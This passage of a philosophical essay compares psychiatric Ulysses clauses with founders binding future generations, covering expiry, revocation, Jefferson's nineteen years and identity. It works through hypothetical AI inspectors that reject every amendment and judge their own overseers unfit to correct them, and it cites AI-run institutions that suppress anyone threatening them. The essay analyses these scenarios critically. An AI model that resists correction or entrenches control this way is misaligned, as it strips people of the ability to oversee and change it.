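Lasalvia and colleagues cite a 2019 meta-analysis in which crisis planning reduced compulsory admissions by 25% compared with usual care. They also describe a French trial in which people who wrote directives with the help of peer workers had fewer symptoms and felt more empowered than a control group. But CRIMSON, a large English trial of joint crisis plans, found no significant effect on compulsory admissions overall. The plans were more cost-effective for Black participants than for white or Asian ones, because Black participants who had a plan used less inpatient care.

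Most of these trials aimed to reduce compulsory admission, whereas a patient uses a Ulysses clause to request it. Suppose P's clause gets him into hospital for three weeks at the start of an episode, and without it he would have spent ten weeks there later. A trial that counts admissions would miss this benefit, because he is admitted once either way. If he would otherwise have stayed just below the legal threshold, lost his flat and recovered without being admitted, the trial would record an extra admission and count the clause as harmful. A fairer trial would measure days in hospital, debts and damaged relationships. Researchers would also ask patients, once they were well, whether they were glad the clause had been used. Until someone runs such a trial, the results for crisis plans support helping patients to plan, but they provide very little evidence on whether it is wise to let doctors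 use force on the strength of a plan.

### Ulysses' crew and the judges

Waldron's second objection to comparing constitutions with Ulysses, as Kis explains it, is that judges have to use their own judgment and Ulysses's crew do not. Ulysses orders his crew to tie him up and keep him tied until they have passed the Sirens. The order is exact, so the crew have nothing to decide, and he is still in command while he struggles. A constitution tells judges to protect something as broad as equality, and they have to work out what this means for laws that its drafters never imagined. Citizens then live under judges' opinions that they did not choose.

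The objection also applies to psychiatry, especially to the clauses that most ethicists prefer. The Dutch directive that required two signs out of eight was close to an exact order, while Gergel and Owen's model depends on the assessors' judgement of the patient's capacity. That judgement protects her from a mistaken admission, but it also makes her doctors less like Ulysses' crew, who followed an exact order.

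Kis accepts that judges are unlike the crew but replies, as he does to the objection from disagreement, that the parliaments Waldron defends are unlike the crew too. Voters elect members to use their own judgement and cannot give them binding instructions. Kis argues that citizens stay in charge if they can control officials afterwards, by removing them or overruling their decisions. Voters can remove politicians at elections, but judges should not have to fear elections, so Kis relies on overruling them. If opposition to a ruling is broad and lasting, elected representatives can amend the constitution, which Kis thinks should be difficult but possible. They can also rewrite a law the court has struck down and see whether the judges accept the new version.

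P would have similar control under Gergel and Owen's model, because once he recovered he could rewrite the clause or ask for a different psychiatrist.

Founders who lock in a rule give up this defence. In the earlier example, the assembly told its AI inspectors to ignore any amendment, so successors could neither overrule nor replace them. Even if the founders worded their ban as exactly as Ulysses worded his order, the inspectors might eventually have to interpret it. His order only had to stay clear until the ship had passed the island, while the ban would have to stay clear for as long as anyone built AI. If, fifty years later, an AI system managed a hospital fund that legally belonged to a charity with no human trustees, someone would have to decide whether the system owned the money.

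### Who could assess a later generation

If founders want a rule that applies only while successors are unable to decide, they need an assessor. The assessor would judge only whether successors can still decide, not how well they decide. None of the psychiatric writers discusses this, so the comparison below is an extrapolation, except for what Kis says about courts.

| Candidate | Who appoints it | Whom it answers to | What it can know |
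|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Usually politicians of the successors' own time | Nobody directly, though a legislature may be able to amend the constitution | Evidence that both sides have presented and challenged |
| International panel | Governments, under a treaty | The treaty's members jointly | How similar problems developed in other countries |
| Citizens' assembly | A lottery picks the members, but organisers pick the question and the experts | Nobody, once the members go home | What ordinary people think after studying the evidence |
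| AI system | The founders or a developer | Whoever can retrain it or switch it off | More records than any person could read, if someone gives it access |

Courts are the best candidate for checking whether particular institutions still work. In 2016, Austria's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential run-off because officials had broken the rules for handling postal votes. It left the choice of president to voters, who voted again that December and chose the same man by a larger margin. Kis adds that an individual can bring a case even if no politician needs their vote, and that judges must hear detailed arguments from both sides.

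However, judges are subject to the same panics as everyone else. In 1944, the US Supreme Court upheld the order excluding Japanese Americans from the West Coast by six votes to three. A government can also capture a court before the court can assess it. In 2015, Poland's new parliamentary majority appointed judges to seats on the Constitutional Tribunal that the previous parliament had already filled.

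An international panel would be harder for one government to capture. Kis defends international human rights courts partly because states tend to be biased when judging how they treat their own people, and partly because the courts draw on wider experience. The countries that join also bind one another, so each shares in the court's authority.

Governments compete over AI, which makes independent assessment difficult. If a panel's finding of impairment would stop AI systems from obeying a country's parliament, that country's rivals would have a strong motive to obtain that finding. A panel could copy the European Court of Human Rights, whose judges serve a single nine-year term and so do not need to please anyone to be reappointed. But the panel would still have no outsiders to call on if both the founders' rule and the suspected impairment covered the whole world.

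A citizens' assembly avoids most of the problems of political appointment. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 randomly selected citizens recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the following year. But if an AI company had been misleading the whole public for years, it would have misled the members of the assembly too.

That may make the assembly useful as a sample of the public. Organisers could show members the evidence the company had hidden, let both sides question it, and see whether the members could weigh it. If most of them could, it would be hard to argue that the public had lost the capacity to decide. With about a hundred members, the margin of error would be roughly ten percentage points, too large to predict a close vote but small enough to show whether most people can follow the argument. The result would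 depend heavily on who chose the evidence, so each side should be able to add material the organisers left out.

### An AI system as the assessor

AI is attractive because it is fast. A Dutch patient may wait four weeks for a ruling, while an AI system could read the records of an entire election in a day. It also would not get tired and need not have a career to protect.

Speed is useful only if the verdicts are sound, which would be hard to check. There is no authoritative record of which past electorates had lost the ability to decide, so a developer could only compare the system's verdicts with those of human experts. Suppose the system and a panel of historians each judged the same 100 votes, each found that voters were able to decide in 50 of them, and the two agreed on 70. Kappa would be (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.40, slightly below the median that Okai and colleagues found when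 they compared clinicians' judgments with formal assessments. For the other 30 votes, nobody could tell whether the system or the historians were right.

Founders would also have to approve the assessor before anyone had seen it handle a real case, whereas a psychiatrist has seen many patients lose capacity and recover.

A more serious problem arises if the AI system that enforces the rule also decides whether successors are fit to change it. In psychiatry, this would be like letting the nurse who is holding a patient down decide whether he still has a right to object. Suppose the assembly's inspectors have misunderstood the ban and are closing charities that the founders never meant to affect. Citizens vote to correct them, and the inspectors must judge whether the citizens were thinking clearly. Because the inspectors mistakenly believe the charities are illegal, they see the vote as evidence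 that something has gone wrong with the voters.

Giving the two jobs to separate systems would help, but two systems from one company could make the same mistakes, as with the founders' alarms. Successors would also need to be able to replace the assessor without its permission, or they would have none of the control that Kis requires.

AI could have the more modest role of collecting evidence for a human court so that the judges can rule in days. Even this would need care, given what happened when Cairns and colleagues added short summaries to the transcripts. If one AI system prepared the summary for every judge, the judges would probably agree more often, but their agreement would be weaker evidence that they were right.

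## Expiry, review and the right to revoke

A Ulysses clause needs two time limits, which are easy to confuse. The first sets how long doctors may hold and treat P during a single episode. The second sets how long the document stays valid, and so whether doctors can use it again in his next episode.

### One admission and the life of the document

The Netherlands first allowed self-binding under the *Wet van 20 november 2006 tot wijziging van de Wet bijzondere opnemingen* (2006), published in the official gazette, the Staatsblad. A directive could authorise at most six weeks of treatment and was valid for one year. The patient could renew it for a year at a time, but an independent psychiatrist had to examine him again and confirm that he understood what he was signing.

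The six weeks were a maximum. If P had been Dutch and a hospital had admitted him under this law on 1 March, the hospital could not have used his directive to keep him there after 12 April. If he had become able to weigh his interests about treatment again on 1 April, the hospital would have had to discharge him that day. When the treatment ended, the health inspectorate had to investigate whether the hospital had followed the directive.

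The Dutch government's *Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg* (2018) replaced this law in 2020. Its chapter on self-binding requires the patient and the care manager to write down the maximum duration of the compulsory care, the circumstances in which it ends, and how long the directive is valid. The chapter gives no fixed figures for either period.

The Washington State Legislature's *Mental Health Advance Directives* (2023), a chapter of the state's legal code, limits admission under a directive to 14 days in any 21-day period. It sets no maximum duration for the directive itself, though a signer may include an expiry date.

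A limit on the length of each admission does not limit the total time a signer can spend in hospital. If her directive never expired, doctors could in principle keep her there for two weeks in every three, or more than 240 days a year, for the rest of her life. An expiry date is not enough by itself either. If a directive were valid for one year but did not limit the length of each admission, doctors could admit someone on its last day and keep her indefinitely.

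The two limits can also conflict, because a directive may be due to expire during an episode. In Washington, a directive in effect because the signer lacks capacity remains in effect until she regains capacity, unless she kept the right to revoke it while incapacitated and has done so. This makes sense for a patient, who would otherwise lose her protection when she most needed it.

### Why the clause yields to a patient who is well

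Under Gergel and Owen's model, P may revoke or revise his directive at any time, but only while he has capacity. He must know this before he signs. His reasons don't have to be good ones. Once he can decide for himself, his earlier self has no better claim to make the decision than his present self, who has to live with the result.

A right to revoke during an episode would defeat the purpose of the clause, because P could cancel it by objecting to the ambulance crew. Western Australia has roughly this rule. *Self-binding directives for mental health treatment* (Del Villar and Ryan, 2020) concludes that a directive there is likely to be ineffective for anyone who expects to object when ill. The table compares Western Australia's rule with others.

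| Place | Rule on revocation |
|---|---|
| Western Australia | Any change of mind cancels the directive, even an informal one by a person without capacity |
| Queensland, Victoria, Northern Territory, Australian Capital Territory | Only a person with capacity can revoke |
| South Australia | A tribunal can revoke for a person without capacity who understands what this means and genuinely wants it, if revocation is appropriate. If the directive says it is irrevocable, the person must also consciously wish to override that |
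| Washington State | A person with capacity can revoke in writing. A person without it can do so only if they chose that option when signing |
| Netherlands, 2006 law | The patient needs the agreement of the psychiatrist who helped write the directive, or a finding of capacity by an independent one |

Washington's legislature let signers choose whether they could revoke while incapacitated, because it found that patients disagree about whether they want that ability. The rule was still in the state's code in 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *Washington § 71.32.080* (2026). A law review note, *The Choice to Limit Choice*, recommends the statute as a model for other states, partly because it gives signers this choice.

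The American and Dutch rules fail in opposite ways. Washington law presumes that an adult has capacity, and a written revocation takes effect on each provider as soon as they receive it. A patient in the first days of mania could therefore cancel his directive before anyone assessed him. The 2006 Dutch law made cancelling harder, but a patient who was well might have needed a second psychiatrist to release him from a document he had signed voluntarily. The one-year limit made that easier to accept, because an obstructive psychiatrist could only delay his release from the document.

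It can be hard to tell when a patient is well enough to revoke a Ulysses clause. Gergel and Owen point out that someone with mania may reason coherently for a while, and even show some insight, without having recovered. They suggest that patients could list the signs of their recovery as well as of their illness. The list would guide clinicians and the tribunal without binding them. In Washington, a patient who thinks she has regained capacity can ask a court to decide whether she has.

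All of this assumes that the patient gets better. Under the 2006 Dutch law, doctors could override a patient's decision about treatment only if the independent psychiatrist certified that the treatment could restore his ability to weigh his interests when making such decisions. A person with advanced dementia will not recover, so a clause that lasts until she regains capacity would bind her for the rest of her life.

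### When the contents go out of date

Suppose P signs a directive and doesn't look at it for ten years. He joins a church and takes a job that sends him abroad, so "bible-bashing" and going travelling, which the directive lists as warning signs, are now part of his ordinary life. The drug he approved has begun to damage his kidneys. He has not revoked the directive because he is well and rarely thinks about it. The right to revoke is little help to him unless something prompts him to reread what he signed.

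Several Australian jurisdictions leave this problem to doctors. In five, doctors may depart from a directive if circumstances have changed and the signer would not have meant it to apply. In Victoria, they may also do so if the signer relied on incorrect information. In South Australia, they may also do so if they have reasonable grounds to believe the directive no longer reflects the person's current wishes. Del Villar and Ryan object that broad exceptions make directives less useful, because patients cannot be confident that anyone will follow them. The objection seems especially strong against the South Australian exception, since a doctor could treat a manic patient's protests as evidence of his current wishes.

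Annual renewal is more direct, because someone has to go through the text with the patient. But it requires yearly appointments for a document the patient may never need, and Gergel and Owen already blame complicated safeguards for the low uptake of Dutch directives. Letting each patient agree on a period with the care manager, as the current act does, seems a reasonable compromise. Someone who has just changed medication could choose one year, while someone whose illness has followed the same course for decades could choose five.

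### Two time limits for an AI rule

None of these laws concerns AI, but the two limits are easy to adapt to it. One would limit how long AI systems may override successors on a single occasion, and the other how long the rule allowing this stays in force. In the earlier example of a company that misleads voters, AI systems might suspend the result for up to six months, under a rule that expires after 25 years.

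A lock-in that founders intend to last indefinitely has neither limit. P has months or years between episodes when he can rewrite his clause. Successors under the assembly's ban on AI property and legal rights would have no such period, however well informed and united they were. The inspectors would reject every amendment for as long as they kept running, which could be millions of years. Even the comparison with dementia is too favourable to the founders, because the woman with dementia cannot revoke her clause only because she has lost the ability to decide, which successors would still have.

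Washington's extension for patients in crisis would be dangerous in a founders' rule. Suppose the ban expires after 50 years, but if successors lack capacity then, it continues until they regain it. If an AI assessor wrongly believes that anyone who wants AI systems to own property must be confused, the ban will never expire. Founders could avoid this by allowing one extension of fixed length.

AI lock-in can be designed to expire. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that an AI-run institution could pursue its values until something outside stopped it or those values implied that it should stop. It adds that an institution could be stable against everything except the decisions of particular people. Founders could therefore set an end date, or allow only a vote by successors to change the rule, and protect that arrangement as carefully as they would have protected the ban. They could not be certain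 that the systems would still obey in fifty years, but they would face the same uncertainty with the ban.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson worked out how long a generation may bind later ones. In the *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, he starts from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use something and take what it produces without owning it.

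Jefferson argues that if a man could bind his land to pay his debts after his death, he could borrow against several lifetimes of harvests and spend the money himself, and the land would then belong to the dead. A society may still make an heir pay, because the heir inherits under that society's laws. But no shared law binds one generation to the next, so Jefferson compares generations to independent nations, which cannot run up debts for each other.

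He then calculates how long a generation lasts. If everyone were born on the same day, came of age at 21 and died at 55, they could bind themselves for 34 years at 21 but for only one year at 54. In a real population people are born and die every day, so he lets a commitment run until most of the adults who were alive when it began have died. Using a French table of 23,994 deaths, he imagines a society in which that many people are born each year. At any moment it contains 348,417 people over 21, and half of them will be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounds up to 19 years.

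Jefferson first applies this principle to public debt and then extends it to every law and constitution. He writes that enforcing one after 19 years is "an act of force and not of right".

People now live longer. Suppose a country has equal numbers of adults at every age from 20 to 80, and everyone dies at 80. One-sixtieth of the founding electorate then dies each year, so half are dead after 30 years. By then, nobody under 50 will have had a say in the founders' decision.

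Jefferson's test is generous to founders because it counts everyone who could vote, including those who voted no. Suppose 60% of the electorate supported the rule, in equal proportions at every age. After *t* years, the surviving supporters make up this share of the current electorate:

0.6 × (1 − *t*/60)

The share falls to half after only ten years. If the rule had passed by a bare majority, its original supporters would become a minority almost immediately. Many younger people may support the rule too, but nobody can know that without asking them.

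Longer lives would extend Jefferson's term. *AGI and Lock-in* lists human immortality among the developments that might stabilise a society's values by default, and if nobody died, the term would never end. Counting newcomers instead of deaths would be better. If nobody died but as many people came of age each year as in the simple model, newcomers would match the founding electorate in number after 60 years.

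Jefferson also argues that the power to repeal a law doesn't leave successors as free as an expiry date would. Repeal would be as good if a majority could always get its way fairly. But the people can't all assemble, their representation is unequal, factions take over public councils, and bribery and private interests get in the way. A law that must be repealed therefore survives more easily than one that must be renewed. Successors under an AI lock-in would be worse off than the citizens he describes, because they could not repeal it.

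### Review every 25 years

Madison replied that automatic expiry might leave a gap with no lawful government, and that regular rewriting would stir up factions. He preferred to infer consent from people's failure to repeal a law. Tremmel (2019), in *Whose constitution?*, agrees with him that constitutions should not expire, but thinks Jefferson was right that each generation needs a say. He proposes keeping a constitution in force by default and having a reform commission examine it every 25 years. The commission would take no more than a year and could propose changes only to individual clauses, so the country would never be without a constitution.

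Tremmel bases the interval on a "generational change point", when citizens who reached voting age after the founding become as numerous as the surviving founders. In a population of constant size, this is the same moment as Jefferson's, because newcomers replace the founders who die. Tremmel does not calculate this point for any country and takes 25 years as a good length. In the simple model, about 42% of the electorate after 25 years would have had no vote at the founding, and everyone would experience at least two reviews as an adult.

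Fourteen American states must regularly ask voters whether to call a convention to revise the state constitution, eight of them every 20 years. Tremmel cites a 1970 count of 72 such votes. Voters said yes in 29 of them, but only 21 conventions took place, because the government or legislature resisted the other eight. A review is therefore unreliable if those in power have to organise it. Tremmel's automatic commission would begin its review without a vote, but someone would still have to appoint its members and pay for it.

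Flexibility may also help a constitution survive. In a study of constitutions written since 1789, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that those that were easier to adapt tended to last longer. This may be partly because calm, stable countries find it easier to agree on amendments. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that founders should make a constitution as rigid as possible if they want it to last.

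A similar commission could review a founders' rule about AI. It would need access to the systems that enforce the rule, and those systems would have to carry out any change voters approved. Otherwise, the commission's reports would have no effect.

### Clauses that nobody may amend

An eternity clause makes part of a constitution unamendable, however many people want to change it. According to Tremmel, the legal scholar Yaniv Roznai examined 735 past and present constitutions and found such clauses in 28% of them. None made the whole text unamendable. Fewer than 30% of the clauses in force since the Second World War mention rights, though people often defend eternity clauses as a way to protect basic rights. More than a hundred constitutions use them to protect a republican form of government, some to protect a monarchy, and Iran's to protect the Islamic character of the state.

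Tremmel argues that founders cannot foresee which institutions will suit the future, and that people usually understand their own interests better than their ancestors did. Defenders of rigid constitutions reply that later generations will act on passion and short-term interest. Tremmel points out that most constitutional clauses protecting the environment or future generations date from recent decades. This weakens the claim that the founders of older constitutions had special foresight, though it does not prove that people have become more far-sighted, because writing such a clause is easier than obeying it.

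He leaves open whether basic human rights are an exception. If they are, founders could justify an unamendable ban on torture far more easily than an unamendable rule about who may own property.

Another defence is that no clause is really eternal, because people can always overthrow the constitution. Tremmel calls this the most cynical argument of all, since people die in revolutions, and cites Iran, where the government brutally suppressed the protests that began in 2009. AI enforcement might remove even this last resort. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a dominant AI-run institution could use few resources to watch anyone who might threaten it and stop them from building weapons or a rival power.

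Tremmel objects less to a temporary bar on amendments. Kuwait's constitution prohibited amendments for its first five years and Qatar's for its first ten. Portugal's requires five years between ordinary revisions, but four-fifths of parliament can vote to start one sooner. In the Intergenerational Justice Review's *Constitutions as Intergenerational Contracts* (2017), all the contributors consider eternity clauses undesirable, though the editors accept that a temporary bar may be justified until a new constitution has gained support. One contributor, Richard Albert, suggests that a country could mark out its most important values and make them very hard, but not impossible, to amend.

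The sentence of the US Constitution that protects the states' equal votes in the Senate also prohibited, until 1808, any amendment that would have let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. Congress banned the imports from 1 January 1808, the first day it could. The temporary bar protected something far worse than unequal representation, but its end date allowed later legislators to act.

### When the danger outlasts the safeguard

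A rule with a fixed expiry date can lapse while the danger it guards against remains. Suppose founders forbid AI systems to launch nuclear weapons and set the rule to expire after 30 years. If the weapons still exist then, the world may lose the safeguard because two governments are in a dispute and cannot agree to renew it. In 1994, the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. The ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it, although the guns were no less dangerous.

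Founders can reduce this risk by letting the protection against change expire while the rule stays in force. After 30 years the nuclear ban would become an ordinary law. AI systems would still obey it, but a legislature could amend it. The bar on amendment that ended in 1808 worked this way, since nothing changed until Congress acted. Similarly, ordinary mental health law still covers P when his directive lapses. Jefferson would object that the power to repeal is not enough, so founders should also schedule a vote at which a simple majority can end the rule.

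A rule could also expire when a condition is met. The nuclear rule might last until the countries concerned had dismantled their weapons, which inspectors could check. A rule that lasted "until advanced AI is safe" would be much less suitable, because people who benefit from the rule could always ask for one more test. Current Dutch directives must include both stopping conditions and a maximum duration, so ending compulsory care does not depend entirely on someone agreeing that the conditions have been met. Founders could likewise set a rule to end when its condition is met or after a fixed term, whichever comes first.

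Successors could also renew the rule by fresh consent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 and required its members to decide after 25 years whether to continue it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, so no later conference has to renew it, although a member can still withdraw with three months' notice. The 2006 Dutch law was better for the patient because it allowed any number of renewals but none for longer than the original year. A similar rule for AI would prevent one generation of successors from binding all later ones.

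Frequent votes add risk when a single mistake would be irreversible. Suppose successors have a 2% chance at each vote of wrongly abandoning a rule that prevents a catastrophe. Over 300 years, the rule would have about a 0.2% chance of surviving every vote if votes were annual, 78% if they were every 25 years, and 94% if they were every century. This is a good argument for longer terms when the harm cannot be undone. But the calculation assumes that the rule is right and that nobody could restore it before the catastrophe happened.

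Very long terms also leave some people without a vote. In the simple model, people come of age at 20 and live for another 60 years. If a rule came up for review only once a century, everyone who turned 20 in the first 40 years after a vote would die before the next one. A 50-year term would give everyone at least one vote, and founders could let a four-fifths majority bring a review forward, as Portugal does.

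Some rules can themselves do irreversible harm. If AI systems can suffer, denying them legal rights for fifty years could cause a great deal of suffering that no later vote could undo. A long term is therefore much easier to justify for the nuclear rule than for the assembly's ban.

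## When the people bound are not the people who chose

The conditions on a Ulysses clause all take for granted that the woman who signs is the woman whom doctors later override. Few writers list this as a requirement, since nobody would expect a hospital to detain her because her neighbour had signed. *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients’ values and preferences* states the principle in a discussion of dementia: one person's directive has no moral authority over the treatment of another. Founders who bind their successors seem to ignore it. Written out as premises and a conclusion, the objection to them is:

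1. A Ulysses clause has authority over a patient because she consented to it.
2. A person's consent gives others authority over that person alone, unless someone else has authorised her to decide for them.
3. Successors neither consented to the founders' rule nor authorised the founders to decide for them.
4. The founders' consent therefore gives the rule no authority over successors.

This objection would stand even if the founders were well informed, under no pressure and willing to accept an independent assessor. It doesn't show that their rule is wrong, but they need a justification for it other than their own agreement.

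Jon Elster came to accept something close to this in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), where he withdrew his 1979 suggestion that elections were a form of self-binding. Rothwell quotes his reasons. Elster's earlier book had attacked functional explanation, the habit of assuming that people created an institution for the sake of its benefits, and he now saw that he had made the same assumption. Elections may protect voters from their own impulsiveness, but "no electorate ever did anything of the kind" for that purpose. He also realised that constitutions "may bind others rather than being acts of self-binding", and may not have the power to bind at all.

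If loyal advanced AI kept enforcing a rule after everyone had turned against it, there would be little doubt that founders can bind people, but the worry that they are binding people other than themselves would become more serious.

Elster opens his discussion of constitutions with Spinoza, who compared the kings of Persia to Ulysses because their ministers obeyed them by refusing any later order that broke the established laws. Spinoza's evidence is Daniel 6, in which officials persuade King Darius to decree that for thirty days nobody may pray to anyone but him, and then catch Daniel praying to God. Darius tries all day to save Daniel, but he has bound himself with a decree he can't repeal, and Daniel is thrown to the lions.

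### The wax in the crew's ears

Ulysses restrains his crew as well as himself. In Lundahl and colleagues' retelling, he stops their ears with wax before they tie him up, so only he will hear the song.

Homer's account makes it fairly easy to accept that Ulysses plugs his men's ears with wax. He first tells them what the enchantress Circe has said about the Sirens, and they take the wax out themselves once the ship has passed. But he says nothing about the next danger, the six-headed monster Scylla, because he fears that the men would stop rowing and hide, and she eats six of them.

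The assembly's ban on AI property and legal rights is closer to the second case. Its delegates heard the arguments for and against, then closed the question to people who had not been born. They could say that a captain has to act when the whole ship is in danger. That is a reasonable defence of the wax, which deafened the crew for only a few minutes and which they could have taken out by hand. The crew also kept their say in later decisions. Soon afterwards they insisted on landing at an island that Ulysses wanted to avoid, where they ate the sun god's cattle, and the god had them drowned. Founders may take that as a point in their favour, since freedom to overrule a wise captain can be fatal, but the crew were at least choosing for themselves.

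### Whether the patient is the same person

Philosophers disagree about whether even P meets the identity condition. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, starts from the common belief that any future person must be either us or someone else, and suggests that different views of identity support different moral claims. He later defended a reductionist view, which *The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism* summarises. On this view, we can ask how far a later person shares an earlier one's body, memories, patterns of thought and character. Once we know, there may be nothing left to discover by asking whether they are the same person.

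Parfit describes a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates in several years. He wants to give the land to the peasants but expects his ideals to fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) retells the ending. He inherits, changes his mind and tries to release her from the promise, but she believes that nobody can release her because the man she promised no longer exists.

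The nobleman is more like the founders' successors than P is, because he has changed his mind without being ill. His wife's reasoning also undermines the document she is defending, because if the older man is a different person, the younger one gave away someone else's inheritance. Founders who say that successors are too different to release them from a rule have the same problem, since they would be admitting that they made the rule for other people.

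*Binding the Self* (2023) offers a test that doesn't require settling what a person is. A person may bind her later self only if her present wishes express the values she will still hold later better than her later wishes will. P probably passes, because he still loves his children while manic, and his request for treatment serves that love better than his refusal does. The nobleman probably fails if he has really lost his socialist values. To pass the test, founders binding their successors would have to know what people in a hundred years will value and express those values better than those people could.

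Angela Sun argues in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?* (2025) that even the same person's earlier consent is not enough. Sun describes a woman who told her boyfriend to push her off a cliff on a rope swing if she couldn't bring herself to jump. At the edge she begged him not to, but he pushed her anyway, and she later said she was glad. Sun argues that he did not have her consent, because people need to be able to protect their own bodies at every moment, even when terrified. If Sun is right, P's clause cannot make forced treatment consensual. His doctors would have to rely on his incapacity and his interests, with the clause as evidence of what he cares about. Sun's argument covers only consent about one's body and leaves room for irrevocable gifts of property, so it might not help the nobleman.

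Sun also discusses a case from the philosopher Tom Dougherty, who thinks the crew may ignore Ulysses while he is out of his mind. Dougherty imagines "Subtle Sirens" whose song leaves listeners calm and rational but permanently changes what they want. If Ulysses hears this song and then orders the crew to untie him, Dougherty says they must obey. Most successors who reject a founders' rule would at worst be like this Ulysses, and many would simply have grown up with different aims.

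In psychiatry, the dispute about past and present selves is sharpest over dementia. Some scholars argue that severe dementia disrupts psychological continuity so badly that the patient is now a new person, to whom the old directive doesn't apply. *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences* objects that people who fear a diagnosis of dementia do not fear it as the end of their existence. *New VSED Advance Directive* considers a woman who asked in advance for carers to stop giving her food and drink in late-stage dementia, and who now reaches for a cup. It argues that she has not revoked her directive, because to do so she would have to understand what it is and that she is cancelling it. Successors who voted to end a rule would understand what the rule was and that they were ending it.

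The sceptics' case is weaker for bipolar disorder, because the patient recovers. Widdershoven and Berghmans treat a Ulysses clause as part of a continuing story in which patient and doctor try to make sense of recurring crises. The people most affected seem to see it similarly, since few of those researchers asked in Germany, the Netherlands and the UK worried that the person in crisis might be someone else. One respondent quoted in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* wrote, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon." The respondent held very different views when ill, but regarded those as "my views" too.

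P becomes well again within months, remembers asking for help and pays the debts himself, whereas successors will never turn back into the founders. A founder who argues that if identity comes in degrees, successors are only further along the same scale, would have to account for this difference.

### Rules that let successors decide

Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how government can rest on consent when a constitutional convention pre-empts the consent of later generations. His answer, as Kis restates it, is that a crowd of individuals can't decide anything together until they have settled how to decide. If every losing side could demand a different method of voting, no vote would be final. People who fix the method and make it hard to change therefore give later generations the ability to decide together, which they would otherwise lack even if they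 were all perfectly rational.

This is a good but limited answer to the objection. Successors who inherit fair elections can use them to ban AI property or to allow it. They did not choose the electoral system, but someone had to choose one before they could choose anything. Waldron replies that settling a procedure is not precommitment, because it rules out no particular decision. If he is right, Holmes has defended constitutions by showing that they are less like Ulysses' ropes than people thought, and founders who want to rule out particular decisions can't use that defence.

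Founders could also make an amendment procedure so demanding that it effectively bans change. Suppose the assembly's article allowed any amendment that all sixty countries approved. Successors could formally change anything, but if each country independently had a 90% chance of agreeing to a proposal, all sixty would agree about 0.2% of the time. Holmes's argument supports procedures that people can actually use to change the law, so it gives no reason to prefer one that nearly always preserves the founders' choice.

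### Commitments that nobody chose

Rothwell argues against the assumption that real commitments must be "imposed on oneself by oneself", which she calls the agent-dependent condition. She thinks this assumption explains why the debate about constitutions keeps returning to democracy. Critics say that citizens never chose the constitution, and its defenders try to show that they did so indirectly. Both sides assume that a commitment has to be chosen. In her view, people often can't control whether they are committed, and commitments can have social and natural sources as well as personal ones.

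A woman whose brother becomes disabled may have duties to him that she never agreed to, and people born after their country joined a treaty against chemical weapons are citizens of a country that must still keep it. If successors can have commitments like these, the fact that they did not choose a founders' rule is not enough to show that it cannot commit them.

However, founders need to show that their rule is one of these commitments. People who inherit a conqueror's laws did not choose them either, and nobody thinks this makes the laws binding. If choice matters less than we assumed, the founders' own choice matters less too, and they would have to justify the rule in another way, such as by the harm it prevents. Rothwell also distinguishes between completing, breaking and undoing a commitment. The sister could fail her brother, and a country can leave a treaty. Successors whose AI inspectors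 reject every amendment could neither break the rule nor undo it, so it would be odd to praise them for keeping a commitment.

### Generations that overlap

Another reply is that founders and successors overlap. People die and come of age every day, so no generation is replaced all at once. Many of those who adopt a rule will live under it for decades, and for them it is self-binding.

Tremmel points out that "generation" can mean an age group or everyone alive at one time. Being alive when founders adopt a rule is different from having a say in it. In the simple model used earlier, people vote from 20 and die at 80. Thirty years after a permanent ban is adopted, half the electorate will have had a vote on it, a third will have been alive but too young to vote, and a sixth will have been born later. After 60 years, no voter will have had a say. The overlap between generations therefore justifies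 a rule for a while, which fits Jefferson's view that it should expire.

A defender could answer that each generation brings up the next and passes on its institutions, so consent is passed on too. Locke, whom Tremmel quotes, held that a man's promises bind him but "cannot bind the children or posterity", because a grown son is as free as his father. Article 28 of the French constitution of 1793, which never took effect, applied the same idea to whole peoples. Parents can pass on reasons for keeping a rule, but their children then have to judge those reasons.

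Some philosophers would say that the people as a whole made the rule, and that it is still the same people. Tremmel finds versions of this view in Hobbes and Rousseau, but objects that the citizens change from one generation to the next. Kis treats citizens as a collective agent, but one that exists only through a shared procedure. Even on the strongest version, in which France in 2100 is the same agent as France in 2000, the comparison with P holds only if the later France is unwell. An agent that has merely changed its mind is usually entitled to act on its new view. And the individuals burdened by the old view would still be different from those who adopted it.

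### Representatives of future people

If successors cannot consent, someone might speak for them. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies and can review their decisions but can't block them. Israel's parliament set up a commission for future generations in 2001 and let it lapse five years later. In the Japanese town of Yahaba, organisers asked some residents to discuss local policy as if they were living in 2060.

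Such representatives can correct for people's tendency to forget anyone who isn't at the meeting. They can speak with some confidence about needs that hardly change, such as clean water and a stable climate, but they know far less about whether people in 2150 will want AI systems to own property. P could appoint his sister as his proxy because she has known him for forty years and can ask him what he wants, whereas nobody has met the people of 2150 or can ask them.

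The unborn also cannot instruct or remove whoever represents them, so they lack the control that Kis requires. Their representative answers only to the living. The Israeli commission, for example, ended when politicians stopped supporting it. A delegate for the unborn could approve the assembly's ban in exchange for a favour, and none of the people represented would ever be able to complain.

A conscientious delegate would probably vote against a permanent rule. A lawyer who couldn't reach her client and knew little about his wishes might agree to a temporary arrangement that protected his property, but she would be very reluctant to sign anything he could never undo. Founders who claim to represent their successors therefore have a stronger case for keeping their successors' options open than for binding them permanently.

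### Deciding as parents do

Parents decide for children without their consent, and the law often lets doctors decide in the best interests of patients who lack capacity. Founders may see their successors the same way, because people who don't yet exist can't decide anything.

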